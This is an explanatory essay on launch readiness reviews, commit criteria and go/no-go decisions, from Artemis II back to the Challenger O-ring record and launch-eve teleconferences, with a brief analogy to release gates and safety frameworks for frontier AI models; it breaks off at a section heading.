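# Flight readiness reviews, launch commit criteria and go/no-go decisions for AI deployment

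## Reviews, launch criteria and the decision to go

A flight readiness review is a formal meeting, usually one to several weeks before a launch, at which officials certify that all parts of a space mission are ready. Launch commit criteria are written limits on weather, temperatures, pressures and other conditions that must be met on the day for a launch to go ahead. The go/no-go decision is a further step, in which someone with the authority tells the launch team to proceed or stop. NASA, the United States space agency, uses this system for its crewed launches and rewrote parts of it after losing the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face a similar kind of decision, since before each release someone has to judge from test results whether the model is safe enough for other people to use.

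The review, the commit criteria and the decision to go are distinct, though the word "go" is used in all three. At the review, officials ask whether the rocket, the spacecraft and the ground equipment are fit to fly, before anyone can know the weather on launch day. The commit criteria cover current conditions, up to the last seconds before launch. The decision rests with whoever has the authority to speak for the whole operation. A rocket can pass its review and still be kept on the pad by weather, as happened in February 2026 to Crew-12, a flight to the International Space Station. According to Spaceflight Now's *Weather delays NASA’s SpaceX Crew-12 flight to the International Space Station* (2026), the vehicle was ready, but forecasters expected winds of up to 28 knots along the flight path, which would have endangered the crew if the capsule had to abort after liftoff. NASA and SpaceX,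 which built the rocket, gave up two launch days.

### Artemis II, from review to liftoff

On 1 April 2026 NASA launched Artemis II, a test flight of about ten days to take four astronauts around the Moon. Its rocket, the Space Launch System, had flown only once before. NASA had planned to launch in March, but after a fuelling test in February engineers found a fault in the helium system that regulates pressure in the rocket's tanks (Byrne, 2026, *NASA targets Artemis II crewed moon mission for April 1 launch*). Managers rolled the rocket back to its assembly building, where technicians replaced a seal.

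By 12 March officials had finished a two-day flight readiness review, and every team had answered "go". Lori Glaze, the NASA official in charge of exploration systems, said the teams were go "pending completion of some of the work" before the rocket returned to the pad (Speck, 2026, *NASA says it's 'go' for Artemis II launch on April 1*). Reviews often end with such open items. In a certification of flight readiness, each responsible party signs that its part is ready to fly and lists any exceptions. NASASpaceflight reported that when SpaceX first flew astronauts for NASA in 2020, the readiness review closed with the signing of that certificate, and a shorter launch readiness review followed a few days later, which included data from a test firing of the engines. During the shuttle years, officials who could not reach a "go" at a review could hold a second one.

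In the last days before a launch, responsibility for the mission's readiness passes to the mission management team, which keeps that role during the flight. The Artemis II team met on 30 March. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) reports that NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, declared the mission go after that meeting, with no open technical problems and an 80 percent chance of acceptable weather.

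Two technical problems then arose on launch day. NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) reported at 5 p.m., with the astronauts already in the capsule, a fault in communications with the flight termination system, which lets ground staff destroy a rocket that veers off course. Without assurance that this system would work, the launch would be no-go. Engineers devised and ran a check that cleared the fault within about a quarter of an hour. Next, one of two batteries in the launch abort system, which pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket, gave a temperature reading outside its range. According to the timeline in SpacePolicyOnline's *Today Still Looking Good for Artemis II*, the team concluded about twenty minutes later that the sensor was at fault and the battery was fine.

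The team then extended a planned hold at ten minutes before liftoff. A hold pauses the countdown, whereas a scrub ends the launch attempt. At 6:22 p.m. the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, conducted the final poll, a roll call in which each team answers "go" or "no-go". All answered "go", and the rocket left the pad at 6:35, eleven minutes after the two-hour launch window opened.

The team could still have stopped the count after the poll, but their options narrowed as launch approached. With six minutes left, they could have held for nearly the rest of the launch window. Between six minutes and ninety seconds, they could have held for up to three minutes, and a longer hold would have reset the clock to ten minutes. With less than ninety seconds left, any hold would have reset the clock to ten minutes, provided enough of the window remained. From about thirty seconds, when an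 automated sequencer took over, a problem serious enough to stop the count would have scrubbed the launch for the day.

### Limits, constraints and waivers

Most of the limits in NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) are numbers that leave little room for argument. The team could not launch through rain, or when peak winds exceeded a limit that ranged from 29 to 39 knots depending on height above the ground. It also could not launch if the temperature at two heights on the pad stayed below a limit for thirty minutes. That limit ranged from 38 to 49 degrees Fahrenheit, depending on wind and humidity. Other limits had exceptions. Lightning within ten nautical miles of the flight path ruled out a launch for half an hour, unless the distance of the clouds and the electric field at the surface met stated conditions. The weather team had to report any hazard not listed in the criteria to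 the launch director, who would decide whether it endangered the mission.

A launch constraint is a recorded problem that forbids launch until someone resolves or waives it. The helium fault was in effect a launch constraint, because it ruled out the March date and no new date was possible until the repair. A waiver is written permission to proceed despite an unmet requirement or an unresolved constraint. Officials grant waivers case by case, so it matters a great deal who signs them. The exception in the lightning rule differs from a waiver because engineers worked it out in advance, with no rocket waiting, and it applies to everyone who meets its conditions.

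NASA addressed that by requiring sign-off from people who did not have a schedule to meet. Under NASA's (2024) requirements for space flight programs, which were due to expire in December 2025, requests to waive technical, safety and medical requirements went to "technical authorities", specialists whose funding did not come from the program they were checking. They had to concur, on the technical merits, before a program could accept a remaining safety risk. If the risk was to human life, the people taking it also had to consent formally, and the responsible manager had to accept it. Before each launch, a separate safety and mission success review prepared the senior safety, engineering and medical officials to concur or refuse. A team member who disagreed with a decision could support it anyway or raise a formal dissent, which could go as high as the head of the agency.

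Engineers can also get past a limit less visibly, by concluding that the instrument is wrong. They did this with the battery on 1 April, probably correctly. Such a conclusion requires no waiver, because it implies the limit was never broken. But the launch then depends on the engineers' judgement of the evidence, and the written limit no longer protects anyone if they are wrong.

### Two errors and a simple rule

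A wrong no-go, which holds back a vehicle that was safe enough to fly, usually does much less harm than a wrong go, which launches one that should have stayed on the ground. It still does some harm, and how much depends on the mission. Crew-12 had good launch opportunities later the same week, whereas Artemis II could fly on any of the first six days of April and then not before the 30th. Fuelling also wears the tanks. California Insider quoted Glaze as saying that each filling "takes a little bit of the life out of those tanks", and that she therefore wanted the next one to be on a day when the rocket could launch.

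People also learn little from either error. After a scrub, nobody finds out whether the rocket would have flown safely. A wrong decision to launch usually goes unnoticed too, because a vehicle with a 5% chance of loss returns safely 19 times in 20, and each safe return can look like evidence that the concerns were unfounded. People may then gradually accept results they once considered outside the design's limits, a process for which the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance".

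A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability of losing the vehicle if it launches today, *L* the cost of that loss and *D* the cost of delay. Launching then costs *p* × *L* on average and waiting costs *D*, so the team should go only if

*p* × *L* < *D*, or equivalently *p* < *D* / *L*.

In an invented example where a delay does 1 unit of harm and a loss does 1,000, the team should go only if the probability of loss is below 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected harm from launching is 0.1 units, compared with 1 for waiting, so the team should go. At 5%, the expected harm from launching rises to 50 units, and the team should wait.

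This form of the rule works only if the delay removes the danger. That is roughly true of wind, which dies down, but much less true of a design flaw that nobody yet knows how to fix. If waiting only lowers the probability from *p* to *q*, the team should go when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is less than *D*. With the same invented costs, suppose a month of work would cut a 0.5% risk to 0.45%. The work saves 0.5 on average and costs 1, so launching now is better than launching in a month, even though the risk is five times what the simple rule allows. Whether to fly that vehicle at all is a separate question, which a team will miss if it compares only launch dates.

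The rule also weighs the harm from delay against the harm from a loss without accounting for who bears each. Delay affects budgets, schedules and managers, while a loss first harms the crew. This is a good reason to require the crew's formal consent, which someone else's calculation can't replace.

### Burden of proof

The rule depends on *p*, which officials often do not have. Before the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022, NASA put the chance of losing the Orion spacecraft at 1 in 125. Wattles (2026) reports in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* that the agency gave no such figure for Artemis II. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said of such estimates, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality." He would say only that the chance of the mission not going exactly as hoped was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2,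 which is different from the chance of losing the crew.

Some arithmetic helps explain his reluctance. A rocket with a true risk of loss of 0.01% survives its first flight 99.99% of the time, and one with a true risk of 5% survives it 95% of the time, so a single safe flight hardly helps to tell them apart. With flights alone, it takes 59 in a row without a loss to rule out a 5% risk at 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to show that the risk is below 0.1%. Engineers therefore fall back on component tests and calculation, and Honeycutt complained that the resulting figures typically involve guesswork.

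Suppose the evidence fits a risk of 0.01% and a risk of 5% equally well. Under the invented costs above, the lower figure means go and the higher one means no-go. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The rocket stays on the ground if those who want to launch must show that the risk is under 0.1%, and it flies if those who object must show that the risk is over 0.1%, because neither side can do so with this evidence.

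A decision theorist might deal with this ignorance by giving each figure a weight and taking the average. With equal weights the average risk is about 2.5%, the expected loss from launching is about 25 against 1 for waiting, and the answer is clearly no-go. The answer becomes go only if the weight on the 5% figure is below about 1.8%. This reasoning seems sound, and it is a decent argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want to launch whenever a loss would be far worse than a delay. But the engineers in the room disagree about the weights themselves. A confident manager can give the 5% figure a weight of 1% and get a go from the same formula, and someone still has to decide whether the manager must justify that 1% or the objectors must refute it.

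However, nobody can fully meet the burden of proof. If NASA had required a flight record proving that the risk was below 0.1%, Artemis II would still be on the ground. An agency can instead break the requirement into smaller claims that people are able to demonstrate. This was straightforward for the flight termination fault because a test was available, and NASA treated the launch as no-go until engineers had shown that the system would respond. Orion's heat shield, which protects the crew during reentry, was a much harder case. It had come back from Artemis I with cracks and divots. NASA spent more than a year working out why, kept a similar shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's return path to reduce the risk, which some critics called inadequate. Glaze said that everyone inside the agency agreed the shield was good. An outsider can infer from a unanimous poll that no team pressed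 an objection, but not how large the risk was.

### The terms on the AI side

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer releases it to outsiders either by running a service, which the company can switch off, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy and no one can recall. Internal deployment is the company's own use of the model, before or without a public release. A release gate is the point at which the company must decide, on stated evidence, whether people may use the model or use it more widely. Much of that evidence comes from dangerous-capability tests, in which testers give the model tasks from a field where skill could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon, and record how well it does. The results measure ability, not the probability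 of harm, and a low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a stop. Safeguards are measures that keep an ability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who gets access, and protecting the weights against theft. A frontier safety framework is the policy that ties thresholds to safeguards and specifies who decides. For each major model, the developer usually also publishes a system card, a report on its tests, risks and safeguards. Thresholds serve some of the same purposes as a rocket's launch commit criteria, and a framework can name a person to make the final decision, much as NASA names a launch director. In both fields, the outcome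 of hard cases depends on who has the authority to say no and what happens when the criteria or the evidence are unclear.

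## The shuttle's readiness reviews and the O-ring record, 1981–1985

The space shuttle flew 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986, and every crew returned safely. On 11 of the last 15 flights, hot gas eroded rubber seals in the solid rocket boosters or leaked past them, which the design did not allow for. The failure of one such seal destroyed Challenger on the 25th flight. NASA's readiness reviews were meant to catch such problems, and their briefing charts record, flight by flight, what officials told one another about the seals.

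### The review chain

*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, a chapter in the presidential Rogers Commission's June 1986 report, describes four levels of readiness review. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that the parts it had built were ready to fly. The certificate went to a Level III NASA project manager at the field centre in charge of those parts. For the boosters, this was the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, where Lawrence Mulloy became the project manager in November 1982. At Level II, the projects certified their readiness to the shuttle program manager at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I review, with the chief engineer, the centre directors and senior people from the contractors.

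The mission management team took charge 48 hours before launch. A day later it held a formal meeting, the L-1 review, to close any open work and go through new or continuing anomalies and the weather forecast.

Officials at each level relied heavily on what the level below showed them. The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* describes how Marshall held several review boards on the boosters before anyone briefed headquarters. A booster problem could therefore pass through five meetings, and before each one someone decided how many charts to spend on it. Mulloy usually gave the last of these briefings.

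### A joint with two seals

Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, packed the fuel into steel cases that workers stacked at the launch site and connected at field joints. In each joint, a steel tongue on one case (the tang) fitted into a slot in the next (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Putty on the inner side kept heat away from the rings. In Thiokol's design, the rising pressure at ignition would push on the putty, squeeze the air behind it and force the primary ring into the gap. If that ring failed to seal the gap, the secondary ring would seal it. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch either ring, according to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*. A similar joint connected the booster to its nozzle.

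Engineers found a flaw in this design four years before the first flight. In a 1977 test, they filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Thiokol had calculated that the tang and clevis would bend together, but they bent apart, opening the joint by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Thiokol did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design as it was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

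NASA gave each component a criticality rating. A component was rated 1 if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and 1R if that could happen only when both the component and its backup failed. In November 1980 NASA rated the field joint 1R, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure had passed 40 percent of its maximum. After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the rating to 1.

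The new rating meant that the joint violated a written requirement that every such system be able to lose a component and still end the mission safely. NASA needed a waiver, and L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied this.

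The change of rating probably didn't alter anyone's thinking. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, testified that he had still expected two working seals except when a joint's dimensions happened to add up badly. Thiokol's and Marshall's problem reports mostly kept listing the joint as 1R, and one system still did so five weeks after the accident, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*. Many of the people who relied on the waiver, which allowed NASA to fly with one dependable seal, believed they had two.

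### What officials heard about the damage

NASA numbered its first flights STS-1 to STS-9 and then used codes such as 41-B and 51-L, Challenger's last flight. The table shows the worst damage on most of the affected flights, with depths in inches, and the Rogers Commission's reconstruction of what officials heard at a later Level I review.

| Flight | Damage to the O-rings | At a later Level I review |
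|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint eroded 0.053 | Nothing before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field joint 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | Some erosion possible and acceptable |
| 41-C, April 1984 | Nozzle 0.034 | Nothing before the next flight |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field joint 0.028, nozzle 0.046, first soot behind a ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Field joint 0.038, gas past the primary ring in four joints | Acceptable risk, citing "redundancy" |
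| 51-D, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.068 | Nothing |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, with 0.032 on its secondary ring | Problem "closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle 0.075, gas past two field-joint rings | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Nozzle 0.039, gas past a ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

The deepest O-ring erosion in a field joint before the Challenger accident occurred on the shuttle's second flight. Nobody raised it at the reviews for the third flight or gave it a number in Marshall's problem-tracking system. Officials began to discuss erosion only in 1984, when Thiokol filed a problem report on flight 41-B.

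By then Thiokol had an argument for accepting the erosion. Its engineers calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at about three times the motor's pressure. Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and in late March officials at the Level I review approved 41-C on that basis. The loss tested in the laboratory was less than 6 percent greater than the calculated maximum. Mulloy later told investigators the margin was a factor of two and a half, but he was dividing a higher limit from later tests, 0.125 inches, by the worst erosion found in a field joint so far. That ratio measures the margin on past flights, so it is useful for the next one only if the damage can't get much worse.

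After the 41-C review, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of the joints. Officials marked the order "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", so 41-C could fly before anyone had carried it out. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984, but Marshall did not deliver the full answer until August 1985, and nine shuttle missions flew in the meantime.

One likely cause of the erosion was the leak test, in which workers pumped air between the two rings after assembly to see whether they sealed. The putty could hide a leaking primary ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200. The higher pressure often blew holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could direct a jet of hot gas at one spot on the ring. Only one field joint showed damage in the first nine flights, but after the change to 200 pounds, more than half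 of the missions had field joint damage. The share of flights with nozzle joint damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure increased. NASA had also changed the putty, reused more cases and stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, so the pressure may not have been the only cause. Still, Mulloy and a Thiokol manager testified that they had known the test could make the damage more frequent. They kept it because they wanted proof that the primary ring could seal.

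On 51-C, in January 1985, gas rushed past the primary rings in two field joints before they sealed, and it heated a secondary ring. Gas passing an unsealed ring wears away rubber much faster than gas striking a sealed one, which had caused most of the earlier erosion. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described a joint that had not yet sealed as a race between the ring's sealing and its erosion.

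Mulloy responded with an urgent message asking for every past case of erosion to be presented at the reviews for the next mission, 51-E. Thiokol's analysis went through Marshall's boards in February. It concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable" and listed cold weather as a factor. By the Level I review on 21 February, the material had been cut from 18 pages to one or two, which did not mention temperature. Officials there were told that the risk was acceptable partly because the joint was redundant, although NASA had formally stopped counting on that redundancy two years earlier.

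### The launch constraint and its waivers

On 25 June 1985 workers at Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown on 51-B in April. Its primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches. In February, reviewers at Marshall had seen projections that erosion in such a joint would be at most 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary. The primary ring eroded more than twice as much as projected, and the secondary eight times as much. Another mission, 51-G, had launched on 17 June, before anyone knew of the damage.

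Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee responded by imposing a launch constraint on 51-F and every later flight. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint on a critical part stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for each flight. He told the commissioners that a constraint required him to "address" the problem at the readiness review by showing that the latest damage was within past experience and that the earlier analysis still held. He thus treated past damage as grounds for a waiver, although under the 1980 rule it was a reason to expect the problem again.

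He told officials at the Level I review on 2 July that the problem was "closed" because all later nozzle joints would have the 200-pound leak test. This made some sense if the putty had hidden a faulty ring on 51-B, but Marshall had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints in flight, and all four had eroded. Two of them had flown in June, and a week before the review nobody had opened them. The other two had flown in April, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of their erosion in any readiness review.

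The constraint did not cover the field joints, which had the less reliable backup ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it should at least be suspect for the field joint. He replied that the field joints already had the higher-pressure test, which guaranteed that the primary ring could seal. His answer was weak because a ring that seals in a leak test can still fail at ignition, when the joint opens.

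Six flights launched under these waivers before 51-L. NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, but neither Arnold Aldrich, the program manager by then, nor Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator, knew of the constraint or any of the waivers. The two Thiokol witnesses who had worked on the problem said they had not known it was a formal constraint either, although company letters cited the record that contained it. In effect, the manager responsible for the boosters' readiness imposed the constraint and then waived it on his own for each flight.

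The files contain no waiver for Challenger's last flight, 51-L. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although it had not found a fix. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked why, Brian Russell of Thiokol answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the proposal but that clerks had entered the closure by mistake, and that this was why nobody raised the constraint at the reviews for 51-L. The dates only partly support him. The entry recording Thiokol's request for closure was made on 18 December, but the entry listing the problem as closed is dated 23 January, eight days after the Level I review.

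### How erosion dropped out of the tracking system

Once officials had accepted erosion, the reporting rules made it easy to overlook. NASA treated an event as an anomaly if it was unexpected or an unexplained departure from past experience. Any erosion was an anomaly relative to the design, since no gas should have reached the rings. But once earlier flights had shown erosion, a new case departed from past experience only if it was worse, so each bad flight raised the threshold for what counted as an anomaly.

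The nozzle erosion on 61-A was 0.075 inches deep, more than the expected maximum of 0.070 that reviewers had seen in February. But erosion on 51-B had since reached 0.171 inches, so Mulloy could accurately report the new damage as "within previously accepted experience". On 61-B both nozzle joints eroded and gas got past a ring in one of them, but officials at the next Level I review heard that there had been no anomalies. The Rogers Commission concluded that following up only what fell outside this "data base" of past experience allowed major problems to get lost.

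Two other reporting channels might have caught the O-ring problem. Until March 1983, the project offices had to report all problems and trends with flight-critical hardware to Level II. NASA then limited the requirement to parts shared by several projects and the interfaces between their hardware. Marshall kept writing monthly lists of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 none went to Level II management. The distribution list was long, but only one copy went to Johnson, to an engineer in flight control.

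Safety staff could also have plotted the damage over time. According to the Rogers Commission, they did little or no such analysis. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance, said that in the right form the data "just jumps off the page at you". NASA had been cutting these staff while flights increased. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had one person who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another who spent a tenth.

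### The flight rate

NASA had promised Congress and its customers frequent, routine and economical flights. One early plan called for weekly launches, and in 1985 the agency was still projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. In *Pressures on the System*, the Rogers Commission found that the nine flights of 1985 had already strained the program, and doubted that the program could have managed the 15 scheduled for 1986.

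The shuttle program was running out of spare parts. By spring 1986 it should have had 50,000 items in stock, but only 32,000 had arrived, after managers had put off purchases to save money. To get Challenger ready for 51-L, workers took 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles, and each removal risked damaging something. Some employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. The two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and astronaut Henry Hartsfield said that, for the first time, someone would have had to delay a launch because its crew was not trained.

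Late changes to the cargo made all this worse. A mission's design was supposed to be fixed 7.7 months before launch, but between 41-C and 51-L only 60 percent of major changes came before then. More than 20 percent came in the last five months, when a change could add about 30 percent to the resources a flight needed. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at Johnson, said he spent more than half his time on unimportant items because they arrived so late.

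For the O-rings, the main effect was that reviews took place before evidence from the previous flight was available. Marshall's booster board for 51-B met before the previous shuttle, 51-D, had launched. Officials held the Level I review for 51-L while 61-C was still in orbit, so when Mulloy reported no anomalies from 61-C, nobody could yet have examined its boosters. They turned out to have erosion in a field joint and damage in both nozzle joints.

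The schedule also affected which questions officials asked. In August 1985 a Thiokol supervisor, Arnold Thompson, wrote that some of the long-term solutions would take several years, and recommended quick changes such as thicker shims and larger O-rings. Larger rings would not have suited the joints Thiokol assembled at its factory, and some of Thompson's colleagues worried that inspectors would confuse two nearly identical sizes. Because no repair was ready, delaying a flight by a month would not have made the joint safer, so comparing launch dates always favoured flying. The alternative was to ground the shuttle until the joint was safe, but the Rogers Commission found that management never called for that. The commission also found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch of Challenger.

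### Concealment or gradual acceptance

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on a failure to pass information upward. It wrote that the officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch that night. Had they known everything, it concluded, they would very probably have stopped the launch. The handling of the launch constraint supports this reading. Marshall was required in writing to report the constraint but did not, and the waivers allowed NASA to keep flying without a fix. Mulloy testified that everyone had known of the concern and that the readiness reviews would show it, but the commissioners searched the papers for 51-L and found no mention of it.

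Diane Vaughan offers a different explanation, the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA essay collection, summarises the causes she gives: pressure to produce, allegiance to hierarchy, the habit of following rules and a culture that demanded businesslike efficiency. Standards can slip in this way without anyone hiding anything, and each step can look reasonable to the people who take it.

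Much of the early record fits Vaughan's account better. Thiokol specialists wrote the first arguments for accepting erosion. Headquarters officials approved 41-C after hearing that some erosion was possible, and six months later they heard it called "allowable". Boisjoly, who became the best-known critic of the joint, testified that he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within the "data base" of earlier flights. Even the Rogers Commission wrote that Moore "was not being intentionally deceived" about the leak test, although he was "obviously misled".

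A briefing on 19 August 1985 casts doubt on the idea that headquarters would have acted if it had known. Thiokol and Marshall presented every known case of erosion to headquarters officials and warned that the field joint's lack of a good secondary seal was "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the 200-pound leak test and met two other conditions. The commissioners thought the erosion history alone should have required action before the next flight. NASA launched that flight eight days later and flew five missions in all between the briefing and the Challenger accident. The officials at the briefing may not have known about the constraint, and they could not have known about the cold forecast for January, but they had most of the other facts.

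Gradual acceptance does not explain everything either. If following rules was part of the culture, someone should have reported the constraint as the rules required. NASA's reporting requirements were scattered over many documents, and people disagreed about which applied, which partly excuses the lapse. It is also hard to say that damage had become normal for engineers who were writing in alarm. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a similar failure in a field joint could cost lives. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that people outside the O-ring task force were obstructing its work. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When a commissioner asked whether he had told anyone, he said that he had, but unfortunately not the right people.

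The two explanations probably apply to different years. Until early 1985, officials at every level accepted erosion more or less openly. After 51-B, people at Thiokol and Marshall knew that something had changed, but the reports that reached top officials still used the previous year's reassuring terms.

### Feynman's objection

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the same report, the physicist Richard Feynman focused more on whether the reasoning was sound than on who knew what. He argued that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint, and a safe landing did not change that. He compared the reviews to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot does not make the next one safer.

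Feynman's best example concerned the phrase "safety factor". Erosion on 51-C reached about a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The ratio would have been meaningful if the engineers had known why erosion varied so much from flight to flight. Their formula for predicting it was partly a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and others half, so even if everything else in the model was right, a ring could erode twice as much as predicted.

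Feynman also collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, while management said 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The safety officer for the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

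The 24 safe flights could not show whether the risk per flight was 1 percent or management's much lower figure. At 1 percent, 24 successes in a row would happen about 79 percent of the time, and at management's figure they would be almost certain. Feynman therefore looked at near failures as well, because a machine with a real chance of failing will usually show signs of trouble first, and the O-rings had shown plenty. His argument does not give the size of the risk. He also wanted complete understanding before anyone treated a past deviation as safe, a standard few complex machines would meet. For the O-rings, a more modest argument is enough. If nobody can explain why the damage varies, nobody can assume that future damage will be no worse than the worst so far.

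Feynman did not settle whether NASA's managers believed their own figure. He wrote that they might have exaggerated to secure funding, or might have been sincere but badly out of touch with their engineers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* (1986) reported him saying that the agency had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines. NASA at first certified an engine part for a given running time only if two samples had run twice that long without failing. When cracks appeared in some turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit became 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Managers then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke.

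Feynman saw no gradual lowering of standards in the team that checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as serious even though no flight had been in danger. This makes it hard to explain the lowering of standards elsewhere by NASA's culture or schedule alone, since the software team worked for the same agency and faced constant requests for changes. Part of the difference may be that the software had to pass the tests again after every change, regardless of how earlier flights had gone. Some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer necessary so late in the shuttle's history.

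## The decision to launch Challenger, 27–28 January 1986

Challenger had passed all its readiness reviews when the mission management team met on 25 January 1986, the day before flight 51-L was due to launch. Forecasters expected rain showers and temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit. NASA postponed the launch because of this forecast, and managers scrubbed the next attempt at 12:36 p.m. on the 27th because of crosswinds. The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 a.m. on the 28th, in colder weather than any previous shuttle launch. A field joint in the right booster leaked hot gas, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

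In the 23 hours before liftoff, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch and then withdrew the advice. The officials who made the final decision did not hear about the advice or its withdrawal.

### The afternoon of the 27th

After the scrub, managers polled everyone about trying again within 24 hours, and nobody raised a concern about the boosters. According to the chronology in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the first question about the cold came at about 1 p.m. from Lawrence Wear, the NASA manager who ran the booster motor project at Marshall. He asked Boyd Brinton of Thiokol whether the company had concerns about the forecast, given what it had said about cold after flight 51-C a year earlier. Brinton telephoned colleagues in Utah, and by 2:30 Robert Ebeling had gathered the engineers who knew the joint best.

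The mission management team had meanwhile met at 2 p.m. and heard that temperatures would stay in the low twenties for about 11 hours. They discussed the pad's drains, the fire suppression system and the water in the emergency showers, but not the O-rings. They decided to proceed with fuelling and asked everyone to call if a problem came up.

Ebeling phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who obtained a more detailed forecast of 22°F at around 6 a.m. and 26°F at 9:38, the planned launch time. McDonald asked for Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, to get involved. He wanted the engineers, not the program managers, to decide what launch temperature they could support.

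The first teleconference began at 5:45 p.m. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, took this as a recommendation to delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that the right people needed to look into. Lovingood suggested including Marshall's director, William Lucas, in the next call and then taking the matter to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager. At 6:30 Lovingood called Reinartz to say that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz visited Lucas's motel room at about 7 and described the concern, but he did not recall passing on the suggestion that Lucas join the call. He later confirmed to the commissioners that it was his decision not to take the matter to Aldrich.

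### The second teleconference

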